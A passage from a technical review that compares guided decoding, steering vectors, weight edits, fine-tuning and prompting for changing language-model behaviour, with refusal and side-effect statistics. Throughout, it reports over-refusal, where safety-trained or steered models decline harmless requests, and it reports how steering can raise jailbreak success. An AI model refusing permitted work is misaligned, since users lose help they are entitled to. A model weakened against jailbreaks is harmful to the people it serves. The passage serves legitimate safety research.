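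The number of interventions was a better predictor of poor results. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens generally did poorly, and the correlation was significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest. Gan and colleagues think the errors build on each other. If the target is uncertain whether to add or subtract and the guide wrongly supplies "+", the next step makes less sense, which makes the target uncertain again and triggers another intervention. In their illustration, a bad guide supplied 28% of the tokens and a good one 12%.

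Limiting the number of interventions didn't help. When the team ignored the guide after it had supplied 15% of the tokens, GSM8K scores fell for all four pairs they tried, in one case from 67% to 58%. The limit blocked good suggestions along with bad ones. Frequent intervention seems to be a symptom of a poor match, so developers can use it to screen pairs. They can measure it on a small sample of prompts without knowing the correct answers.

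Their remedy, BlendIn, still calls on the guide only when the target is unsure, but it mixes the two models' predictions:

$$P(w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{guide}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{target}}(w).$$

The weight α depends on how confident each model is. If $\hat p_g$ and $\hat p_t$ are the highest probabilities that the guide and the target give to any token, and $w_g$ is the guide's top choice, then

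$$\alpha = \frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_g + \hat p_t} + 0.1\,P_{\text{target}}(w_g),$$

with a maximum of 1. The second term gives the guide slightly more weight if the target also considers its choice plausible.

Suppose the target gives "−" a probability of 38% and "+" 20%, while the guide gives "+" 40% and "−" 35%. Nudging would choose "+", the guide's most likely token. BlendIn sets α at about 0.53, which gives "−" 36% and "+" 31%, so it chooses "−" because the target's 18-point gap outweighs the guide's 5-point gap. When the two models use different tokenizers, BlendIn mixes probabilities only for tokens that are in both vocabularies.

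The formula can't help when the guide is confident but wrong, because it gives a more confident guide more weight. This may be why the gains were small. On samples of 100 questions, BlendIn's largest relative gain was 50%, but this was a rise from 10% to 15% on XSTest. On the full test sets, three of nine scores rose by one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error, and the other six didn't change. The XSTest scores from the samples and the full sets are too far apart to compare. For the pair that rose from 10% to 15% on the sample, Nudging scored 90% on the full set, so the scoring may have differed.

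BlendIn is therefore a cautious way to combine two models, but it needs a good guide. Developers still have to test each pair, and they can use the intervention rate to identify early which pairs to drop.

### What the guide passes on

A guide passes on its mistakes to each new target model, along with its way of opening a reply and its tendency to refuse. Over-refusal is the clearest example. With the same Qwen guide, refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 43.6% in the 70B version, even though the larger model was presumably better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

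A weaker guide can make a model both more restrictive and less safe. Chawla and colleagues guided Qwen2.5 7B with two chat models from its own family. With the 7B guide, the model refused 40.0% of XSTest prompts and 94.6% of HarmBench's standard requests. With the 0.5B guide, it refused 78.9% of XSTest prompts but only 70.7% of the HarmBench requests. Refusal rates on AdvBench were almost equal, at 99.2% with the 7B guide and 97.7% with the 0.5B guide, so testing on AdvBench alone would have given a developer little reason to avoid the smaller guide.

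Gaps in the guide's safety can also spread to a target that doesn't have them. When the developers applied ALIGNBEAM to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already has safety training, the share of WildJailbreak replies that the judge rated safe fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. For a version fine-tuned for wealth management, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%, even though the same guide improved that model's results on four other sets of harmful requests.

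The developers blame the weak WildJailbreak results on attacks whose harmful part comes after the guided opening. That could explain why the guide fails to help, but not why it makes a safer model worse. More likely, these attacks work on the small Qwen model, which then steers the target towards a compliant opening.

The guide also determines how refusals are worded, so counting refusals by matching set phrases can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct guided the base version of the same model, the judge rated 99.6% of AdvBench replies harmless, but phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1%, because the Llama guide declines politely in words that weren't on the phrase list. Phrase matching alone would make this guide look worse than no guide.

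A shared guide is therefore best suited to models with little safety training of their own, such as base models and specialized models that no longer refuse reliably. It adds the most protection against direct harmful requests in these models, which also have the least resistance to jailbreaks for it to weaken. If a model already refuses well, developers should compare its guided and unguided versions on elaborate jailbreaks before using the guide.

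## Which kind changes behaviour most when they are tested side by side?

No kind of intervention was the most effective in every comparison. Guided decoding did best in an early test on toxic text. Fine-tuning beat most steering vectors at making a model mention a chosen topic, and one weight edit beat several steering methods at making a model resist jailbreaks. A written instruction, which changes nothing inside the model, often did at least as well as the methods it was compared with. Only the two oldest studies below tested all three kinds together, and both used GPT-2, which has no chat or safety training.

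### Early tests on toxic text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had language models continue them. They scored each continuation for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Most of the openings were harmless, but GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of the harmless ones.

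The researchers then tried several ways to reduce this. Their main data-level method was to continue pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents with little toxic content. One decoding-time method raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, and another banned a list of swearwords and slurs. They also tested plug-and-play language models (PPLM), which use a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. They class PPLM as a decoding method because it runs at that stage, but it acts on activations, as steering does.

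A year later, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar test on a larger GPT-2 model. Its method fine-tunes one guide model on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones, then adds twice the difference between their logits to the target model's logits. The paper compared this method with further training, PPLM and GeDi (an earlier method that also uses a guide model). The table gives the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

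| Method | 2020 test, GPT-2 Small | 2021 test, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48% | 52% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 36% |
| PPLM | 17% | 52% |
| Banned words | 43% | Not tested |
| Higher logits for non-toxic tokens | 39% | Not tested |
| GeDi | Not tested | 22% |
| DExperts | Not tested | 13% |

PPLM had the lowest rate in the first test and almost no effect in the second. The two tests used different sizes of GPT-2 and different versions of the toxicity classifier. PPLM also had an advantage in 2020. It was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per opening, compared with 25 for the other methods, so it had fewer chances to write something toxic. If every continuation has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one in $n$ attempts is

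$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A result of 17% in 10 attempts implies that $p$ is about 1.8%, which would give 37% in 25 attempts, worse than the 23% for further training. The real correction is probably smaller because some openings are much riskier than others, but PPLM's first place in 2020 is still doubtful.

DExperts had a different advantage, because it learned from toxic comments as well as non-toxic ones. When Liu, Sap and colleagues generated text with the non-toxic guide alone, 46% of openings still led to toxic text. When they kept only the toxic guide and subtracted its predictions from a scaled-up copy of the target model's, the figure was 19%. Most of the benefit therefore came from modelling toxic text, which further training on good text doesn't do. Preference optimisation can also learn from bad examples, but neither study included it.

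Scoring each method on the most toxic of 25 continuations also makes the differences look larger, because most single continuations are harmless with or without an intervention. When human raters compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than unmodified GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse.

### Fine-tuning against steering vectors

More recent comparisons use chat models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a method can make a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies. It uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features, with 144 training examples for each. The tests ran Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on ordinary instructions.

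A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. This is a strict measure for steering, which can easily add the concept but make the answer worse.

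| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small weight change | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
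| Difference-in-means | Subtracts average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature from the dictionary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting came first mainly because of its score on the larger model. It scored about the same as LoReFT on the 2B model but far higher than every other method on the 9B model, probably because larger models follow instructions better. The score for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts.

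ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means both steer by adding a single vector to the activations, and differ only in how they find it. ReFT-r1 trains the vector, and scored more than twice as high. But training doesn't always help. Another method that learned its vector from the same examples scored 0.026, the lowest of all. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, but scored only 0.098 for steering.

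LoReFT is hard to classify because it learns from examples but changes activations. AxBench counts it as fine-tuning. If it were counted as steering, the best steering method would beat LoRA and full fine-tuning. AxBench therefore gives little reason to prefer changing weights over changing activations, but it suggests that learning from target replies usually works better than averaging activations.

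Poor tuning doesn't explain the low scores for steering. For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions and used the best one on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust.

However, the results may not carry over to safety, because few of the concepts relate to it. AxBench rewards a model for answering the question while also mentioning something else, whereas a refusal replaces the answer. A method could therefore do badly on AxBench and still be good at making a model refuse.

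Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. A feature labelled "baseball" may respond to something else, and steering with it will then fail. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of using labels written by a language model. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and used these features to steer Gemma 2 9B.

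With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their original labels still scored badly, so choosing better features seems to help. But the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new concepts. Simpler labels also improved prompting, which still scored higher than the features.

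They suggest that AxBench also used a single steering strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing one for each concept. Their own selection of features is a bigger concern. Testing only the most promising features can show that some of them steer well, but a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests needs a feature for that particular behaviour, and the dictionary may not have a good one.

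### Prompts, steering and decoding on chat models

Si and colleagues tested safety directly, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Their study covers only methods that need no training, so it has no fine-tuned models. One of the several written prompts it includes, goal prioritisation, tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and gives two examples.

The steering methods include contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference-of-means vector, and spectral editing of activations (SEA), described earlier. CAA used one vector for refusal and another for sycophancy. The decoding methods need no separate guide model. DoLa compares predictions from the model's later and earlier layers. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that encourages bad replies, then reduces the logits of the tokens that score highly in that run.

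| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.5% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 90.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Goal prioritisation | 99.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| CAA, refusal vector | 75.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| CAA, sycophancy vector | 79.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| SEA for truthfulness | 67.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
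| DoLa, upper layers | 70.0% | 98.5% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| ROSE | 82.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% | 70.0% |

The two prompts raised refusals of harmful requests in all four models. The steering vector built for refusal raised them in Mistral but lowered them in both Llama 3.1 models. ROSE showed the same pattern, raising refusals by 15 points in Mistral and lowering them by 18 in the 70B model. A developer who had tested either method only on Mistral would have expected it to raise refusals in the other models too.

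The sycophancy vector seems to have worked better than the refusal vector, but it made the models' replies much worse. Mistral's MT-Bench score dropped from 8.2 to 1.7 out of 10, and the 70B model's dropped less, from 9.0 to 6.4. Some of the extra refusals may be poor replies that contained a phrase from the refusal list.

ROSE improved truthfulness most, with the highest accuracy of any method in all four models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 31% to 45%. But it lowered every model's accuracy on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. All the prompts lowered BBQ accuracy too, and goal prioritisation reduced Mistral's from 87% to 47%.

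The apparent increase in bias may partly reflect how the test was run. Goal prioritisation also reduced the 70B model's accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, from 64% to 22%, although its MT-Bench score rose slightly. A model that still writes good answers has probably not lost most of its knowledge. More likely, the long safety prompt interfered with the short question-and-answer format used for both MMLU and BBQ.

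The version of SEA aimed at bias raised BBQ accuracy by two or three points in Mistral and Llama 2, but it lowered MT-Bench scores from 8.2 to 5.1 in Mistral and from 7.0 to 1.5 in Llama 2. In the two Llama 3.1 models, it lowered BBQ accuracy as well.

Over-refusal changes the ranking again. Mistral refused 9% of harmless XSTest requests without any intervention, 12% with ROSE, 19% with the refusal vector, 23% with the Llama 2 safety prompt and 38% with goal prioritisation. The safety prompt made Mistral refuse more harmful requests than ROSE did, but also more harmless ones. DoLa lowered over-refusal to 5% but barely changed how Mistral responded to harmful requests.

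The SAGE prompt, which tells the model to judge whether a request is safe before answering it, appeared to make Mistral refuse every harmless request, even though Mistral's MT-Bench score rose to 9.1. The 100% refusal rate is probably too high, because the phrase matching described earlier would count an answer as a refusal if it first explained why the request was not harmful.

Si and colleagues also combined a prompt, a steering method and a decoding method in eight ways on Llama 2 7B. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, but one removed a side effect of the Llama 2 safety prompt. The prompt alone raised over-refusal from the unmodified model's 40% to 91%, and adding SEA and ROSE brought it down to 37%. With DoLa instead of ROSE, over-refusal was 83%, so ROSE probably caused the drop.

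### When settings don't carry over

The 0% refusal rate in the table comes from the truthfulness version of SEA on Llama 3.1 70B. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.95 to 1.00, the lowest possible, so it was no longer giving usable answers to anything.

The smaller models had shown no sign of this. The same method had changed their refusal rates by at most half a point and lowered their MT-Bench scores by less than 0.4. Si and colleagues used almost the same settings for the 70B model. They recomputed the edit from that model's activations, applied it to ten layers as before, and raised one threshold from 99.8% to 99.9%.

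As with the bias version of SEA, the failure barely showed in the multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 41.1% to 40.9%, and MMLU from 63.8% to 61.7%. These tests require only a short answer or a comparison of probabilities, while MT-Bench requires whole replies, in which small errors at each token can build up.

Spectral editing may still work on a 70B model despite this result, because the researchers didn't search for settings that suited that model. They recommend an automatic search for each new model. Developers also need to read some of the model's full replies before relying on its scores.

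### Weight edits against steering

Steering pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount, although only a few parts of the model may be responsible for refusal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to find those parts and then change their weights. For an attention head or a feed-forward neuron with weights $W$, the edit is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert},$$

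where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. For an input $h$, the component's output along the steering direction becomes

$$\hat v^\top (W+\Delta W)h = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}\right)\hat v^\top W h.$$

The edit therefore multiplies the component's existing contribution to refusal and leaves its output in other directions unchanged. If the component contributed nothing for a given input, the edit has no effect, whereas a steering vector would still have been added at full strength.

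The size of $\lambda$ depends on $g$, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control how large the edits are and how many components they affect. If $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.5 gets a $\lambda$ of 1.5, one with −0.4 gets −1, and one with 0.05 is unchanged. Editing a small number of attention heads produced most of the effect on safety.

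The researchers tested the method on harmful requests with jailbreak text added by two attacks, GCG and the stronger ADV-LLM. Utility is the average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and AUSteer are steering methods that also select individual parts of the model.

| Method | Refusals under attack | Utility |
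|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit made the model about as safe as the strongest AUSteer setting did and kept much more of the model's utility. Part of this advantage may come from choosing better components, since each method makes its own selection. Sun and colleagues point out that the experiment can't separate this from the effect of editing weights. AlphaEdit also edits weights and had almost no effect, but it is designed to change individual facts and edits only one layer.

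Comparing methods at the same level of over-refusal or utility is more convincing than comparing their best scores. On Llama 2 7B, Steer2Edit and one steering setting both refused about 66% of a set of borderline requests. At that level, Steer2Edit refused 88% of attacks and steering refused 61%. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also accepts images, both methods could keep utility at 76.0%, where Steer2Edit refused 98% of attacks and steering refused 85%.

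The result for Llama 2 70B is less clear. Steer2Edit raised refusals from 67% to 97%, but average utility fell from 52% to 36%, and accuracy in school mathematics fell from 48% to 27%. Moderate steering reached only 79% refusals but kept average utility at 48%, so a developer might reasonably prefer the steering vector.

The study also includes models fine-tuned on the same refusals used to build the steering vector. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more attacks but often caused over-refusal and a sharp fall in utility, especially in Mistral 7B. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, had hardly any effect. The test put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because the training set was small and contained only refusals, whereas developers normally add ordinary requests with helpful answers to prevent over-refusal.

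### The same examples for steering and fine-tuning

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, July 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning, because it used the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers for both. It tested questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship, which a model may answer differently in English and Bulgarian. The aim was to make Gemma 3 12B give the same answers to English questions as it would give in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

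Manev used the same answer pairs to build a CAA steering vector and to train a LoRA adapter with DPO. A third method told the model to answer from the perspective of a person from the target group. Manev then measured the distance between the answers to the English questions and those in the target language, where 0 means that the same answers appeared equally often. There were nine tests, one for each combination of three languages and three ways of building the pairs.

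Prompting, steering and DPO each reduced the average distance over the nine tests from 0.60 to 0.53. Prompting had the best result in five tests, DPO in three and steering in one. A different choice of language or answer pairs could have made any of the three look best.

The methods differed clearly only outside the task. Manev wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per language about everyday customs and counted how often the model chose the answer typical of the target culture. The unmodified model chose it 33% of the time, compared with 86% with the prompt and 33% with either steering or DPO. Steering and DPO changed only certain kinds of factual answer, while the prompt made the model use a much broader perspective that it already had.

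Steering was also the most likely to disturb answers about facts that needed no correction. By the study's measure, one Spanish steering vector worsened the answers for 234 subjects in this group and improved them for 58. The DPO adapters changed these answers least.

Steering needed far more tuning to reach the same average. For each language and set of pairs, Manev tried steering at all 48 layers with 15 strengths, or 720 settings, but kept the DPO settings fixed. DPO might have scored higher with a similar search. The task also doesn't test safety, and a perspective that a short prompt can produce may be easier to achieve than reliable refusal under attack.

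### Why the rankings disagree

The studies rarely tested the same combination of methods.

| Comparison | Prompting | Data-level | Weight-level | Decoding-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu, Sap and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Si and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
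| Manev | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four comparisons on chat models includes both fine-tuning and a decoding method. GenARM's near-tie with DPO, described in the previous section, partly fills this gap because both learned from the same preferences, but that comparison measured which replies a judge preferred, not how often the models refused. We also can't combine the studies into a full ranking, because they tested different behaviours. Fine-tuning beat steering in AxBench at getting models to mention topics, and ROSE beat the refusal vector on Mistral at getting the model to refuse harmful requests.

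How much a method is tuned can change its rank, even on the same model. Si and colleagues tested CAA on Mistral 7B at one layer and one strength, both taken from earlier work. It raised refusals by only 7.5 points, while MT-Bench fell from 8.2 to 5.6. Sun and colleagues tried a range of strengths on the same model, and CAA did nearly as well as their own weight edit. They also used different attacks and a different layer, so strength isn't the only possible explanation. Still, a comparison at default settings mostly tests how well the defaults suit the model.

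The rule for choosing the best setting also matters. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama 2 70B, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals under attack from 78.9% to 79.4% but reduced utility from 48.1% to 37.9%. Someone choosing by safety alone would pick the higher strength, which would make steering look much more damaging than it needs to be.

A fair test of all three kinds would use the same set of safety examples, with both good and bad replies, to train the adapter, compute the vector and train the guide. Researchers would try the same number of settings for each method on separate requests. They would then compare refusals of harmful requests at the same level of over-refusal and utility, using full replies that a judge had checked for coherence. The comparison would also include a good safety prompt, since some of the methods above did no better than one.

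## What else does each kind change in the model?

Training on refusals can make a model decline harmless requests or stop answering exam questions. Steering can change a model's political answers or weaken its refusals, even when the steering vector is unrelated to both. Many weight edits together can ruin a model's general ability. In guided decoding, the guide model's mistakes carry over into the output token by token. Developers can switch off steering and guided decoding more easily than they can undo training, but steering has the least predictable side effects.

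### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal starts with the weights that different requests share. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" is $u^\top h$, where $u$ is the stored vector for that token and $h$ is the last activation. One step of supervised fine-tuning on a harmful request adds $\eta(1-p)h$ to $u$, where $p$ is the current probability of "Sorry" and $\eta$ is the step size. For any other request, with activation $h'$, the logit for "Sorry" then changes by

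$$\eta(1-p)\,h^\top h'.$$

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, the first for violent wording and the second for harmful intent. A harmful request gives (2, 1), and a question about killing a Python process gives (2, 0). The harmful request's dot product with itself is 5, and its dot product with the Python question is 4, so training the model to refuse the harmful request also pushes the Python question towards refusal, 80% as strongly. Training on a helpful answer to the Python question pushes the other way. If $p$ is 50% for both requests, the two steps cancel in the first number, and only harmful intent still raises the refusal logit.

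Safety datasets therefore need harmless examples, and the mix matters. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics. Safer versions generally refused more harmless requests on XSTest. With safety examples from BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share grew. With another dataset, Aegis, a few examples greatly reduced successful attacks, but larger shares sometimes increased them again. Noisy examples and a narrow range of risks may explain why adding safety data sometimes made the models less safe.

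A developer who adds more refusals to the training data also has to add more general data to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Portuguese-language model, increased the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data fixed. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until it was trained on more examples of that kind. These checks used only 34 harmless requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

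*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested mixes of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal. Using 1,200 of each gave the best balance. The tests used one base model, so the ratio may not suit another.

The wording of the replies also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusal statement from the reasons for refusing. Models trained only on the reasons had fewer false refusals than models trained on the statements or on both, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. A model can probably learn to attach a stock apology to surface features such as violent words, because the apology is the same for every harmful request, while a reason has to describe the particular harm.

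### When safety training costs ability

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak requests with safe replies. They compared updating every weight with training a LoRA adapter, and tried adding 12,000 general examples to the training data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | MT-Bench | MMLU | Competition mathematics |
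|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, with general data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

The MMLU score of 9.3% is well below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, so the model can't only have forgotten facts. It must often have failed to choose an option at all. This fits the replies the researchers read, in which the model frequently refused harmless instructions. DPO on all weights lowered MMLU to 11.8% but hardly changed MT-Bench, at 7.37, the reverse of the pattern with spectral editing.

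Using general data reversed most of the loss but also removed most of the protection on WildJailbreak. It removed less on the other two safety tests, where attack success still fell from 10.8% to 3.2% on one and from 24.6% to 3.2% on the other.

LoRA kept nearly all of Llama's ability without any general data. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the weight change, which was largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. Mistral 7B lost slightly more ability, with MMLU falling from 56.8% to 53.4%. LoRA also isn't reliably strong enough, since repeating STAR-1 with it on small reasoning models gave weak results. These ability tests contain few requests that look dangerous, so a good score doesn't rule out over-refusal.

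The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. The models' general ability fell substantially when safety training came first, but was preserved when it came second. A safety dataset that worked well at the end of one developer's training may therefore damage general ability more if another developer uses it in the middle.

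### How steering disturbs other behaviours

Adding a steering vector changes every feature that isn't at a right angle to it. In the earlier toy example, the refusal vector was (3, 4), and adding half of it moves an activation by 2.5 along the refusal direction. If another feature lies along (0.8, 0.6), the same step moves the activation by 0.5 × (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) = 2.4 along that feature, almost as much.

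Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the total disturbance as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(x-h))^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $x$ is the steered one and $f$ ranges over the features that steering should leave alone. Nobody can list all these features, so the researchers estimate the cost of each direction from how activations vary in ordinary text. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Their own method chooses the steered activation with the least disturbance for a given amount of steering. At equal steering success, it improved accuracy by up to 20% over adding a vector.

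Accuracy is only one of the things that can change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each vector targeted refusal, hallucination or bias, and the researchers then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. They summarised the unintended changes as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

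where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out.

Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76%. Vectors that removed refusal also reduced accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores stayed fairly stable, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed these changes.

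Even vectors with the same purpose had different side effects. Of two methods used to steer Llama away from making up facts, one also made it contradict a supplied document less often, and the other made it do so more often.

The refusal vectors made the models less safe, so the figures for hallucination and bias are closer to what a developer would see after a real safety intervention. Siu and colleagues left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, and because these models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

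Much of the damage depends on how developers choose the settings. The standard test rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without that check, unintended changes usually grew and often more than doubled.

### Steering compared with prompts and training

Yang, Jiang and colleagues released SteerScope, a broader set of tests with 15 measures, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task, taken from AxBench, was to add a concept to the reply rather than make it safer.

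No steering method made either model express the concept more strongly than the main prompt did without causing more side effects. The best learned method raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.30 out of 2, but worsened eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated score, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Side effects therefore seem to come partly from related concepts, not just from general disruption.

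The next table shows how much relevance and fluency the 2B model's replies lost. Both scores run from 0 to 2, so a loss of 0.6 is large. "Other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
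| LoRA | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector expressed the concept equally well in both settings, so testing only the intended effect would have shown no problem in the other languages, where the vector did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, and some methods might do better at other layers.

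### When an unrelated vector weakens refusal

Steering a model for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as making it more open or changing how it talks about itself, can also change how easy it is to jailbreak. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors of this kind in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on which behaviour the vector targeted, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the success rate of harmful requests usually changed by less than 15 points.

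A vector's direction explained the pattern better than its purpose did. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a vector and the model's refusal direction had a correlation of −0.92 or stronger with the vector's effect on attack success. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks easier, while those that pointed towards it made attacks harder. One of the vectors that pointed towards refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

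Li and colleagues tried to reduce the vector's effect on attack success by removing its refusal component before using it, but the average change shrank by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. Refusal probably involves more than one direction, and later layers may also restore what the edit removed.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published a better repair in August 2026. Their method learns which direction to remove. For a steering vector $v$ and a learned direction $\hat r$ of length 1, the repaired vector is

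$$v^* = v - \hat r\,\hat r^\top v.$$

The search for $\hat r$ has one goal and two limits:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f.$$

The safety loss falls when the steered model gives more probability to typical refusal tokens after a harmful request. The effect loss measures how much the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's output on the task the vector was made for. The third loss rises if the model becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests. During training, the software gives more weight to a limit when the current direction breaks it, and less once it is satisfied.

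The table gives the average attack success rate over three steered behaviours and seven test settings. The training did not include three of the attacks.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

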